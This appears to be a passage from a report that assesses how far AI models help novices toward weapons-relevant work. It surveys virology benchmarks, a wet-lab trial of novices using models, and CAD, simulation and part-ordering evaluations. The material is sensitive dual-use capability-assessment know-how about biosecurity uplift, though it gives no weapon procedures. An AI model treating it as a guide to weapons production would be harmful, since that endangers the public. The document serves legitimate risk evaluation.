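Not every specialist concluded from the April accounts that the overall risk had changed much. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026, reports that the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy considered the net effect of chatbots such as Claude on present biosecurity risk relatively limited. He thought this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology.

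### Errors that a novice cannot detect

In 2024 Stewart called it foolhardy to rely on a language model for any safety-critical task. Models have become more reliable since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks.

Small error rates add up over a long procedure. Suppose a model writes a 20-step brewing guide and each step has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole guide is right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. A novice who can't spot mistakes is left with that 36% chance, while a brewer who spots and fixes half of them raises it to about 60%. Most brewing mistakes only spoil the taste, and the brewer learns something from a bad batch. Mistakes matter more in procedures where an early one makes every later step useless. OpenAI's graders accounted for this by giving no credit for advanced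 steps if a participant had missed a preliminary one.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who said they were 100% certain averaged about 45% accuracy with models and 35% without. Using models improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify the models' answers. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Comparing answers can expose a disagreement, but a novice may be unable to resolve it, and two models that agree may have learned the same mistake from the same source.

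Checking a model's answers can even make results worse. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. Some of the gap may come from novices wording their questions poorly, but Zhang and colleagues also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some novices were presumably rejecting correct answers. As models improve, a beginner who simply trusts them will be right more often, so this limit protects less than it did in 2023. The remaining mistakes will be harder to catch, because a beginner who has learned to trust the model has less reason to look for them.

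### What the training data leaves out

Developers train models mostly on material they can collect, but some of the most useful material on weapons is classified, and other material is proprietary. A large brewery, for example, has years of fermentation records, including the failures, and no reason to publish them. Stewart listed the lack of such specialised knowledge as a second inherent limit of language models.

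How much this matters depends on the weapon. Biologists publish a great deal, as OpenAI's participants discovered, whereas governments have kept the details of nuclear weapon design secret for decades. Less of the information needed for nuclear weapons is therefore public, which weakens the first step of Stewart's argument. But this doesn't make a model more useful, because most of what the public can't read is also missing from its training data. A capable model might still infer some missing details from published fragments, as a good engineer would. Those details would be guesses until somebody tested them, and a user could easily mistake them for established fact.

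Stewart expected the limit to weaken in two ways. A developer could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on specialised documents. Or software could look up relevant passages in such documents and add them to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Both require access to the documents, which a state laboratory or an arms manufacturer has but a lone beginner almost certainly doesn't.

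Having the documents may not be enough. A model that drew its answers from the centrifuge plans A.Q. Khan stole would have started with their gaps and mistakes.

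## Can a model find out why a physical process is failing?

A home brewer grows some yeast in a flask before brewing day, but two days later there is no foam. Any brewing handbook lists half a dozen reasons why yeast fails to grow, and the hard part is working out which one applies to this flask.

### The diagnostic loop

To troubleshoot with a model, the user describes a symptom, and the model proposes possible causes and a check that would help to tell them apart. The user carries out the check and reports the result, and the model revises its list of causes. These steps repeat until the process works or the user gives up.

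Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that the yeast was dead, a 30% chance that the room is too cold, and a 20% chance that the yeast has already finished and sunk to the bottom. It suggests measuring how much sugar is left. The brewer finds that the sugar hasn't dropped, which rules out finished yeast and raises the other two chances to 62.5% and 37.5%. Moving the flask somewhere warmer for a day will help show which of the two is the cause.

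The model's only information about the batch is what the brewer reports. If the brewer misreads an instrument, the model may rule out the true cause, and all its later advice will address the wrong problem. A temperature log or a clear photograph is more reliable than memory, but a beginner may not know what to photograph.

The brewer also has to carry out the advice properly. Suppose the culture is contaminated, and the model says to boil the flask and start again. The brewer boils it but then touches the rim with an unwashed hand, and the next culture goes sour too. The brewer reports that boiling didn't help, so the model rules out contamination. A clumsy repair makes a correct diagnosis look wrong, and a novice is least likely to notice the mistake.

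Advice about equipment can fail in simpler ways. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe trying a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech and frequently told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A text-based model seemed to avoid this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still list weaknesses of leading systems that include counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space.

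Each round of troubleshooting takes as long as the process itself. If a culture needs three days to show whether it is growing, and the brewer tests six equally likely causes one at a time, finding the right one takes 3.5 rounds on average, or ten and a half days. A model that narrows the list to two cuts the average to 1.5 rounds, or four and a half days, but every round still uses up material and needs working equipment.

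### Models against virologists

The best-known evidence that models can diagnose laboratory problems comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) attributes the study to researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The test has 322 questions, which cover fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge for practical laboratory work, according to the news site eWeek. Experts wrote the questions, and members of the human comparison group had or were studying for doctorates in virology.

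OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the leaders of a later laboratory trial. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight sets of biology questions. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists, and the best model's score had risen more than fourfold since late 2022.

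The 94% is the share of experts the model outscored. If typical experts get one question in five right, a model can outscore nearly all of them while getting fewer than half the questions right.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also needs careful reading. It describes models as up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores. On the institute's open-ended biology questions, for instance, experts scored 38%, so a model that beats them by 60% scores about 61% and still loses more than a third of the marks.

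Written tests also leave out much of the work a user would have to do. Someone who understands virology has already examined the failed experiment, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. The model answers once, and nobody has to try the answer on real equipment and report what happened. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can suggest plausible causes from a competent description, but that is only one part of troubleshooting.

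### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a test, run in the summer of 2025, of whether such knowledge helps beginners with laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests.

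Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus, in this case a harmless one. The other two tasks were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement of RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

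| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with models and five without succeeded at all three. One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

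The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a new analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that using a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The best guess is a modest gain, but the interval includes no gain, and an analysis devised after seeing the results deserves less trust than one planned beforehand.

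Cell culture showed the clearest difference. Among all participants, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it passed among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). Across the full groups, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues conclude that models improved performance in cell culture, which is slightly stronger than the results justify. They tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks.

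People with models also tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, although Active Site's own summary reports 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones. But getting people started still helps them, and someone who reaches the later stages within eight weeks might finish with more time.

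### Why the test and the trial differ

The VCT compares a model with experts, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who have the web. A model can outperform a virologist on the VCT and still add little for a beginner who already has good instructional videos. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Models of the same period did help novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which included virology troubleshooting tasks. But as Scale AI points out in its summary, someone would still have had to put those answers into practice. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two studies as complementary. Their results are consistent if much of the benefit is lost when people try to apply the answers in a laboratory.

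Some of the benefit may disappear because novices ask poor questions or fail to recognise poor answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a sick culture seems an obvious thing to show a model. Neither uploading more images nor using the models more heavily predicted success in cell culture. Photographs could still help, because people in trouble probably upload more of them, which would hide any benefit.

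The models also often recommended the wrong fragments and reagents when participants had to choose them for DNA assembly. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. The errors were in sequence analysis, which is done on a computer, so better software could remove them even if participants' lab skills didn't improve.

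The main result also depended on a few able people. Active Site explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at the separate tasks, but that works only if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could try virus production, so the calculation needs only the rates for virus production and DNA assembly. In the internet-only group, multiplying 12% by 18% gives about 2%, but the actual completion rate was 6.6%. The same people evidently tended to succeed at both tasks. Because there were so few of these people, chance could easily have put one or two more in one group than in the other.

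Laboratory trials may underestimate what models can do. METR notes that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, and that people may take months to learn to use a model well or to build helpful tools around it. On the other hand, participants in this trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or join the separate tasks into one process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project.

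### Other laboratory evidence

In their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.26). Experts also helped participants who got stuck, and the published totals for the second attempt don't add up. The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the model than for its success rates.

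Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying, from its internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That finding means little without a comparison group, because nine novices also succeeded at all the core tasks in the Active Site trial, five of them without a model. AISI has a firmer result for writing instructions. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a workable written procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used the internet alone, but this doesn't show that they could carry the procedure out.

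As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. Such trials are slow. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Trials with expert teams would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

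Forecasts are a poor substitute for trials. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since scores on written tests have often risen faster than forecasters expected, and at least some of that improvement will probably carry over to laboratory work eventually.

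Professional use also provides some weak evidence. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 1% saw AI delivering value in the laboratory itself, compared with 54% in regulatory submissions and reporting. The published shares add up to less than 100%, which suggests that each person named only one area, so the other 99% may still find AI somewhat useful in the laboratory.

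All these laboratory studies are in biology. There seem to be no similar trials in machining or rocketry, although people do use models for such problems, as in the diagnosis of a failed rocket test in Yemen.

### Can text or video pass on a skill?

Many experts told Bajema and Zarka that they had doubts about novices, reflecting the view that people have to learn hands-on skills through practice rather than from text. The September 2026 review also describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers.

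But much of what specialists call tacit knowledge is arguably only unwritten. An experienced brewer may never have told anyone that a healthy culture smells faintly of bread, but could say so if asked. The VCT supports this argument, since it claims to cover tacit knowledge, and its questions could do so only because somebody had put that knowledge into words. Models can learn such knowledge once enough people have written it down. However, even a perfect description doesn't give someone the manual skill to pour a liquid without contaminating it.

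Video lowers the barrier further. In the Active Site trial, 55% of novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive with no teacher, although the task depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning figures had assumed 53%. The result still counts, as they argue, against the belief that people need a mentor to learn such skills.

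The cell culture result counts less clearly in favour of AI. Models seemed to help more with cell culture than with any other hands-on task, but participants mainly got step-by-step instructions from them, and both groups could watch the same videos. The models may have helped people choose a good procedure without improving their technique. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text, and that augmented reality might eventually help. However, the Los Alamos volunteers found video and speech distracting and generally went back to reading.

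Specialists' estimates of the barrier aren't very reliable either. The 17 virologists in the forecasting study expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of the superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. People who do delicate work every day may have forgotten how long it took them to learn it.

A model could help someone learn a skill it lacks, though the dispute usually assumes otherwise. A coach can improve an athlete's stride without being able to run as fast, because the coach gives feedback after each attempt and the athlete learns by running. A model that explains why a culture died could shorten a novice's practice in the same way. The novice would still need to practice, with material to waste and somewhere to work unnoticed. Novices can also learn common laboratory techniques from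 many videos, but steps specific to weapons have far fewer public demonstrations, if any.

Both laboratory studies compared the use of a model with the use of the internet alone. Neither included a group with a human teacher, so they don't show how much of an experienced technician's help a model can replace.

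## Can a model design parts and simulate how they behave?

Design happens mostly on a computer, so a model can do more of it alone than it can of laboratory work. Design includes writing engineering software, such as a program that calculates how far a beam bends, running simulations in software that specialists have already written, which includes setting them up, and producing precise three-dimensional shapes that a machine could make. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others. Biologists use separate, specialised models to design molecules and proteins.

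An image generator can draw a convincing shelf bracket in seconds, but a workshop couldn't make the bracket from the picture. The picture gives no dimensions or tolerances (how much each dimension may vary). Tolerances matter because a 5 mm screw won't pass through a hole that came out at 4.9 mm. The picture also doesn't specify the material, the weight the bracket must hold or how to make it. The manufacturing method limits the shape. Folding a steel strip, for example, always leaves a rounded inside corner, so a bracket drawn with a perfectly sharp one can't be made that way.

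### From a requirement to a revised bracket

Suppose someone wants a shelf 200 mm deep that holds 20 kg of books on two steel brackets, and the front edge may sag by no more than 1 mm. Each bracket carries 10 kg, a force of about 100 newtons. The model has to choose the rest of the design, and it proposes an L-shaped bracket folded from a strip 30 mm wide and 4 mm thick, with two screw holes in the upright leg.

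For computer-aided design (CAD), a language model usually describes a part's shape in a short program. Running the program produces a CAD file, often in a standard format called STEP that most engineering software can open. In a program for a bracket, for example, the thickness appears as a named number, so changing that number should rebuild the whole bracket with the holes still in the right places.

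Next comes the stress calculation. The model treats the horizontal arm as a beam fixed at one end, with the books spread evenly along it. If W is the load, L the length, b the width, t the thickness and E the stiffness of the steel, then:

- sag at the front edge = 3WL³ / (2Ebt³)
- greatest stress = 3WL / (bt²)

With E at 200,000 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre), the arm sags by 3.1 mm and the stress reaches 125 MPa. Ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at around 250 MPa, so the bracket is strong enough, but it sags three times as far as it should. Sag is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, so the model increases the thickness from 4 mm to 6 mm and rebuilds the file, which reduces the sag to 0.93 mm.

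Most real parts are too complicated to analyze with a formula, so engineers use finite element analysis, which divides the shape into a mesh of small pieces and calculates how each one moves and how much stress it carries.

A model can check much of this work itself. It can measure the finished file to confirm that the holes exist and that the surface encloses a solid. It can run the finite element software on the plain arm, compare the answer with the formula, and repeat the run with smaller pieces to see whether the answer settles. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the answer never settles, because the calculated stress keeps rising as the pieces shrink. An engineer would recognise that the drawing needs a rounded corner. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a set of agents for such simulations, checked its solver against three problems with exact solutions and found that halving the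 size of the pieces cuts the error to about a quarter, as it should.

But the model can't check whether the requirement was right. It covered only the weight of books. If somebody leans on the front edge and puts 30 kg on one bracket, the stress passes 330 MPa and the steel starts to bend permanently. The model also can't calculate whether the supplier sent the right grade of steel, whether the strip cracked when someone folded it, or whether the screws will hold in that particular wall. To find out, someone has to put up the shelf and load it.

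### Tests of computer-aided design

Stewart judged in 2024 that models appeared incapable of producing functional designs, but his example was a picture. Researchers have since tested models on writing CAD programs, which is a much better measure of design ability.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 600 objects for *Text2CAD-Bench* and had models turn them into programs, with up to three retries if a program failed. They scored most of the results on three measures: the share of attempts that gave no valid shape, the average distance between the generated surface and the correct one, and overlap, which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. A perfect copy has an overlap of 1, and two identical cubes offset by half their width have an overlap of 0.33. The table gives the invalid share and the overlap for descriptions of how the object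 looks, rather than instructions for building it.

| Model | Simple shapes | Standard features | Complex shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% invalid, overlap 0.59 | 20% invalid, overlap 0.50 | 68% invalid, overlap 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% invalid, overlap 0.54 | 44% invalid, overlap 0.48 | 70% invalid, overlap 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% invalid, overlap 0.44 | 13% invalid, overlap 0.35 | 13% invalid, overlap 0.20 |
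| Text2CAD (specialised) | 11% invalid, overlap 0.08 | 6% invalid, overlap 0.04 | 2% invalid, overlap 0.04 |

The complex group includes shapes made by sweeping an outline along a curve or blending one outline into another. GPT-5.2 failed on about two-thirds of these, and its overlap score overstates its performance because it counts only the attempts that worked. Text2CAD, a model built for this purpose, almost always produced a valid solid, but the solid looked almost nothing like the description. It would have ranked first on complex shapes if success had been measured only by whether the program ran.

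Overlap with a reference shape doesn't show whether a part would work, so *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) added engineering checks. It gave eight models one attempt at building each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 resulting programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those (18% of the total) also met the stated requirements and some basic manufacturing rules, such as a minimum wall thickness.

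Where possible, Singh and colleagues then simulated the same load on the generated part and the reference part. Parts from the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference in 46% of these comparisons. Some of the mistakes were hard to see. One generated program wrongly tied other dimensions to a flange's radius, and at the smallest radius the calculated stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part.

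The eight models were much better at editing a part than at creating one. In 1,071 cases, a model passed the editing task but failed to create the same part from scratch, while the reverse happened in only 231. This is partly because editing a part that already works requires only one change. It also means someone with a good design file can get more help from a model than someone who starts with a description.

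Parts from real products are harder to reproduce. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on industrial components described in text, drawings, photographs or rendered images. Programs by GPT-5.5 ran successfully 93% of the time, but the parts they produced scored only 0.38 for volume overlap with the originals and 0.14 for surface overlap. Li and colleagues point out that a program can run and still leave out a bracket's mounting holes. The surface score is severe, though, because it heavily weights edges and thin details, and a photograph often doesn't show the back of the object.

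### What happens when the model gets feedback

Singh and colleagues allowed only one attempt, whereas engineers normally revise their designs. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 engineering briefs with numerical limits on properties such as stress, movement and buckling. One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle that can survive a rollover. The agent submits a CAD file, and separate software runs the stress analysis and reports which requirements the design failed.

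Agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models made 400 first attempts, and none met every requirement. After one round of feedback, one of the 400 revised designs did. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief, received increasingly detailed reports, and fully met 9 of the 50 briefs. The average share of requirements it met rose from 38.8% after two attempts to 60.5%, which took 68 minutes of model time per brief.

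The score of zero in 400 probably understates the agents' ability. Son and colleagues examined the nine successes and found that some were real engineering repairs, such as adding bracing to a steel column. In others, the physics had been mostly right from the start, and the design had failed because its file lacked labels the checking software needed. Some of the other failures may also have been clerical.

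The most recent test better reflects current models. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 written design tasks and let it run code, inspect its results and revise them. Six tasks described a shape, and six described only what the object had to do. All 12 designs met every listed requirement, and 11 consisted entirely of valid solids. For one task, a bracket to hold a motor in line with a screw shaft, Astra's first saved version met all eight requirements. Its calculated misalignment under load was 0.0033 mm, against a limit of 0.05 mm.

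These tasks had easier pass marks than the briefs that Son and colleagues used, so the difference between the two studies doesn't measure how much the models improved. A list of a dozen requirements also leaves out a lot. A robotic gripper got full marks although nothing fixed the drive gear to the motor's shaft, so the motor couldn't reliably turn it. Astra could search the web, and the reference objects were public, which may have helped. Without web access, it still met every listed requirement on the four hardest tasks, but only two of the four designs were valid throughout, compared with three when it could search.

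Astra was less reliable at reading engineering drawings. It left two small holes out of a simple bracket but included them when the researchers removed most of the dimensions from the drawing, so the mistake evidently wasn't due to missing information. In its model of a 28-part engine, three parts were invalid and others lacked holes needed to join them, so nobody could assemble the engine even on screen. Astra also read an upside-down 6 as a 9 on one of the engine drawings and made the head of a part 9 mm thick. Its revisions didn't reliably help, because fixing one error sometimes introduced another.

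Stewart's 2024 judgement is therefore out of date for ordinary single parts and some simple mechanisms. It still holds fairly well for objects like the aircraft engine he imagined a model designing. Astra couldn't copy a much simpler engine from complete drawings, and copying should be easier than designing.

### Agents that run simulations

To simulate airflow around a building, someone has to describe the geometry, divide the space into a mesh, set the wind speed and air properties, run the solver, and interpret the output. *VFEAgent* (2026) describes how earlier AI tools for stress analysis handled single steps and needed people to connect them, whereas newer agents attempt the whole process. Many of the tests use OpenFOAM, a free fluid-flow program that users control through folders of text files, which suits a language model.

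Reported scores for agents on easy problems have been nearly perfect for some time. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, cites one system that succeeded in every one of more than 450 fluid-flow cases and another that solved over 99% of beam problems correctly. Scores are lower on harder benchmarks such as FoamBench, part of the *CFDLLMBench* (2025) suite, which has 110 basic and 16 advanced OpenFOAM cases. According to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), an agent called Foam-Agent got 88.2% of the basic cases and 62.5% of the advanced ones to run.

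*Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that a newer agent succeeded on seven of the same 16 advanced cases (0.438), compared with four (0.250) for the previous record. This is a large improvement, but a difference of three cases is weak evidence. Simulations that run can also be wrong. Another agent, ChatCFD, ran 82.1% of its cases but got the physical conditions and main flow features right in only 68.1%.

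In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that tests built on tutorial examples hide this difference. Their own benchmark separately scores whether the run finishes, whether the numerical solution is sound, and whether the quantity the user asked about meets the set criteria.

A wrong simulation can look normal. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could handle two-dimensional flow around a single obstacle but had trouble with errors that didn't stop the program, such as a mesh that failed to represent the obstacle. With that error, an engineer simulating wind around a chimney would get a plausible result for wind with no chimney in its path. The stronger of the two models tested, GPT-5.2, more often built a mesh that matched the requested shape.

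Stress simulation has a similar problem. *CAX-Agent* (2026) cites FEABench, an earlier test with commercial simulation software, in which 88% of the instructions models wrote could be executed, but whole problems remained difficult to solve. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents for structural analysis have usually handled tasks with a few steps, whereas modeling a real structure often takes hundreds or thousands.

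Newer models are attempting a wider range of work. In *MechFoundry* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 set up and ran engineering analyses of 50 objects, including furniture, toys, vehicle parts and buildings. Letting an agent choose the loads and supports saves the user a lot of work, but the results depend on those assumptions, and a beginner is unlikely to question them.

### Why software has advanced fastest

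Models can make far more attempts at software than at engineering design, both in training and when working on a task, because software errors show up sooner. A misspelled command usually produces an error message within a second that names the faulty line, and an agent can correct the line and rerun the program dozens of times in an hour. A stress simulation may take minutes or hours, and testing a metal bracket requires cutting, folding and loading it.

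The experiment by Son and colleagues suggests that feedback matters. Returning the stress analysis to the models usually improved the results, while having them reason for longer before submitting a design didn't do so consistently. In the longest run, the biggest improvements came after the agent received images of the part from 21 angles and, later, when the reports included how far the part fell short of each requirement and under which load. The agent was also accumulating attempts throughout, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of better feedback from that of more feedback.

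The other reason is training data. The web holds enormous amounts of code, much of it with explanations and corrections, but far fewer design files that record how someone built up a shape. Wang and colleagues describe one widely used collection of 178,000 designs that contains only flat outlines stretched into solids, with none of the rounded edges or curved surfaces of ordinary products. Companies also tend to keep their design files private. Li and colleagues usually couldn't get the manufacturer's CAD file for a product in a photograph, so experts had to approve reconstructed shapes as the correct answers.

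Wang and colleagues tested how models perform when they can't rely on their knowledge of code. They asked for the simpler shapes again, this time as sequences of CAD commands instead of programs in Python, a common programming language. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of invalid shapes on the simplest level rose from 13% to 67%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate barely changed on that level, but its shapes became much less accurate on the next. Much of these models' apparent design ability seems to be programming ability applied to shapes. The poor scores of the specialised CAD models also suggest this, since those models were trained on shapes but had far less general knowledge of code.

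In 2024, Stewart listed the lack of language models trained for simulation and functional design as a limit, and he expected this to change. Researchers have since trained models on CAD programs and on OpenFOAM files. But the larger gains so far have come from general models that got better at code. Anyone who uses these models can benefit, including weapons makers, as when Claude was used to write missile software.

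Fast feedback catches only the errors that the computer can detect, and better programming won't remove this limit. A program that confuses centimetres with millimetres will run to the end without an error message and print a wrong number.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the software solved its equations correctly. An AI model can do much of this by refining the mesh or comparing the result with a known formula. Engineers must also validate the simulation by checking that the equations describe the real object, which requires someone to measure it.

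The shelf bracket shows how far a correct calculation can be from a part's real behaviour. The calculated sag of 0.93 mm is correct for a bracket fixed to a perfectly rigid wall. If the plaster gives way enough for the bracket to tilt by half a degree, the front edge drops by another 1.7 mm, almost twice as much as the bending. Refining the mesh would not reveal this, because the simulation did not include the wall.

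Simulations of fluid flow are harder to validate. Air breaks up into eddies too small and numerous for most simulations to follow, so the software uses approximations that researchers have adjusted to fit measurements. An approximation that works well for air moving along a flat surface may be inaccurate where the flow separates from a sharp corner. Choosing the right one takes experience with how past simulations compared with experiments.

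Benchmark scores provide little evidence of how closely simulations match the behaviour of real parts. Singh and colleagues compared one simulation with another, so a model passed if its result agreed with the reference calculation, even if a real part would have behaved differently. Zou and colleagues also tested only on computers, and they warn that their functional results depend on the assumed loads, materials and supports.

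This is why specialist software still matters. Agents mostly operate existing programs such as OpenFOAM and CalculiX, a free program for stress analysis, as Stewart expected in the short term. His longer-term suggestion, that models might remove the need for specialist software, is harder to support. Users of the established programs have spent years comparing results with experiments and learning where the programs go wrong. A model may well be able to write a new solver in an afternoon, but the solver would have no such history, and its owner would need measurements to know when to trust its results.

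Such measurements are expensive and often private, like the specialised documents missing from models' training data. An organisation with its own test records can use them to correct an agent's simulations, but a newcomer with the same software has to get parts made and test them.

Simulation can still reduce the number of tests. A soft wall adds about the same sag to a 4 mm bracket as to a 6 mm one, so the calculation ranks them correctly even though it gets the amount of sag wrong. Someone could therefore discard the thinner design without building it. The calculation becomes misleading if the builder then uses 8 mm steel to fix the remaining sag, because most of that sag comes from the wall.

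## Can a model get a physical object made?

Once the design file for a shelf bracket is finished, someone still has to find a machine or a company that can make the shape, obtain the steel, pay for the work, check the result and screw the bracket to the wall.

Stewart argued that producing parts or materials would directly increase the risk of proliferation. Other kinds of help have no effect until somebody acts on them, but this kind produces an object. In 2024, he saw models' inability to design real objects as the obstacle. That obstacle has largely gone for ordinary single parts, so the limits are now mostly in the rest of the production process.

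### From file to object

| Link | What an agent can do | What needs people or premises |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturable design | Choose a shape that the process allows, and revise it after feedback | Deciding what the part is for, and testing it |
| Machine or supplier | Compare services, or write instructions for a machine | A workshop, or a company that accepts the order |
| Materials | Identify a suitable grade and find a seller | Storing, handling and loading the material |
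| Payment | Fill in the order, if it has access to an account | A person or company that owns the account |
| Inspection | Compare measurements and images with the design | Instruments, and usually hands to position the part |
| Assembly | Write instructions, or direct a robot that is already set up | Hands, tools and space for anything out of the ordinary |

Most of the agent's share is office work, but inspection can go wrong in ways that someone holding the parts would notice at once. Suppose the bracket and a matching wall plate come from different workshops. Each should have two holes 60 mm apart, give or take 0.3 mm. One arrives with a spacing of 60.3 mm and the other with 59.7 mm, so both pass. But the spacings differ by 0.6 mm, and two 5 mm screws in 5.2 mm holes can absorb a mismatch of only about 0.4 mm. An agent that compared each part only with its own drawing would approve two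 parts that don't fit together. A careful agent would have prevented this by working out the combined tolerance before ordering, though a person with a drill could fix the problem in five minutes.

### Ordering parts from a service

Online manufacturing services let a customer upload a CAD file, choose a material, pay, and have the part delivered. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Shapeways Advances Digital Manufacturing through Generative AI* (2023), a company announcement, describes one service that offers a dozen kinds of 3D printing, six conventional methods, and hundreds of materials and finishes. The customer needs neither a workshop nor the skill to run the machines, because the service provides both.

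Some services also check whether they can make the part. Machine Design's *Generative Design, Artificial Intelligence and Manufacturing*, written from a manufacturer's point of view, describes software that tests each uploaded part in a digital model of the production process and returns advice within hours. A customer who drew the bracket with a perfectly sharp inside corner might learn that it can't be folded that way. An agent can treat this advice much like a program's error message, changing the file and uploading it again. The advice doesn't cover whether the part will do its job.

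An agent with a browser and a payment account should be able to place a standard order online. Ordering an unusual part is more likely to involve talking to an engineer, who may well ask what the part is for.

The service's staff can see the file but may not recognise what it shows. The Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* summarises an April 2018 workshop in Berlin, where European and American specialists worried that a printing company might make an export-controlled part without realising it. They also thought smaller companies might lack the resources to keep up with the rules.

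### Using one's own machines

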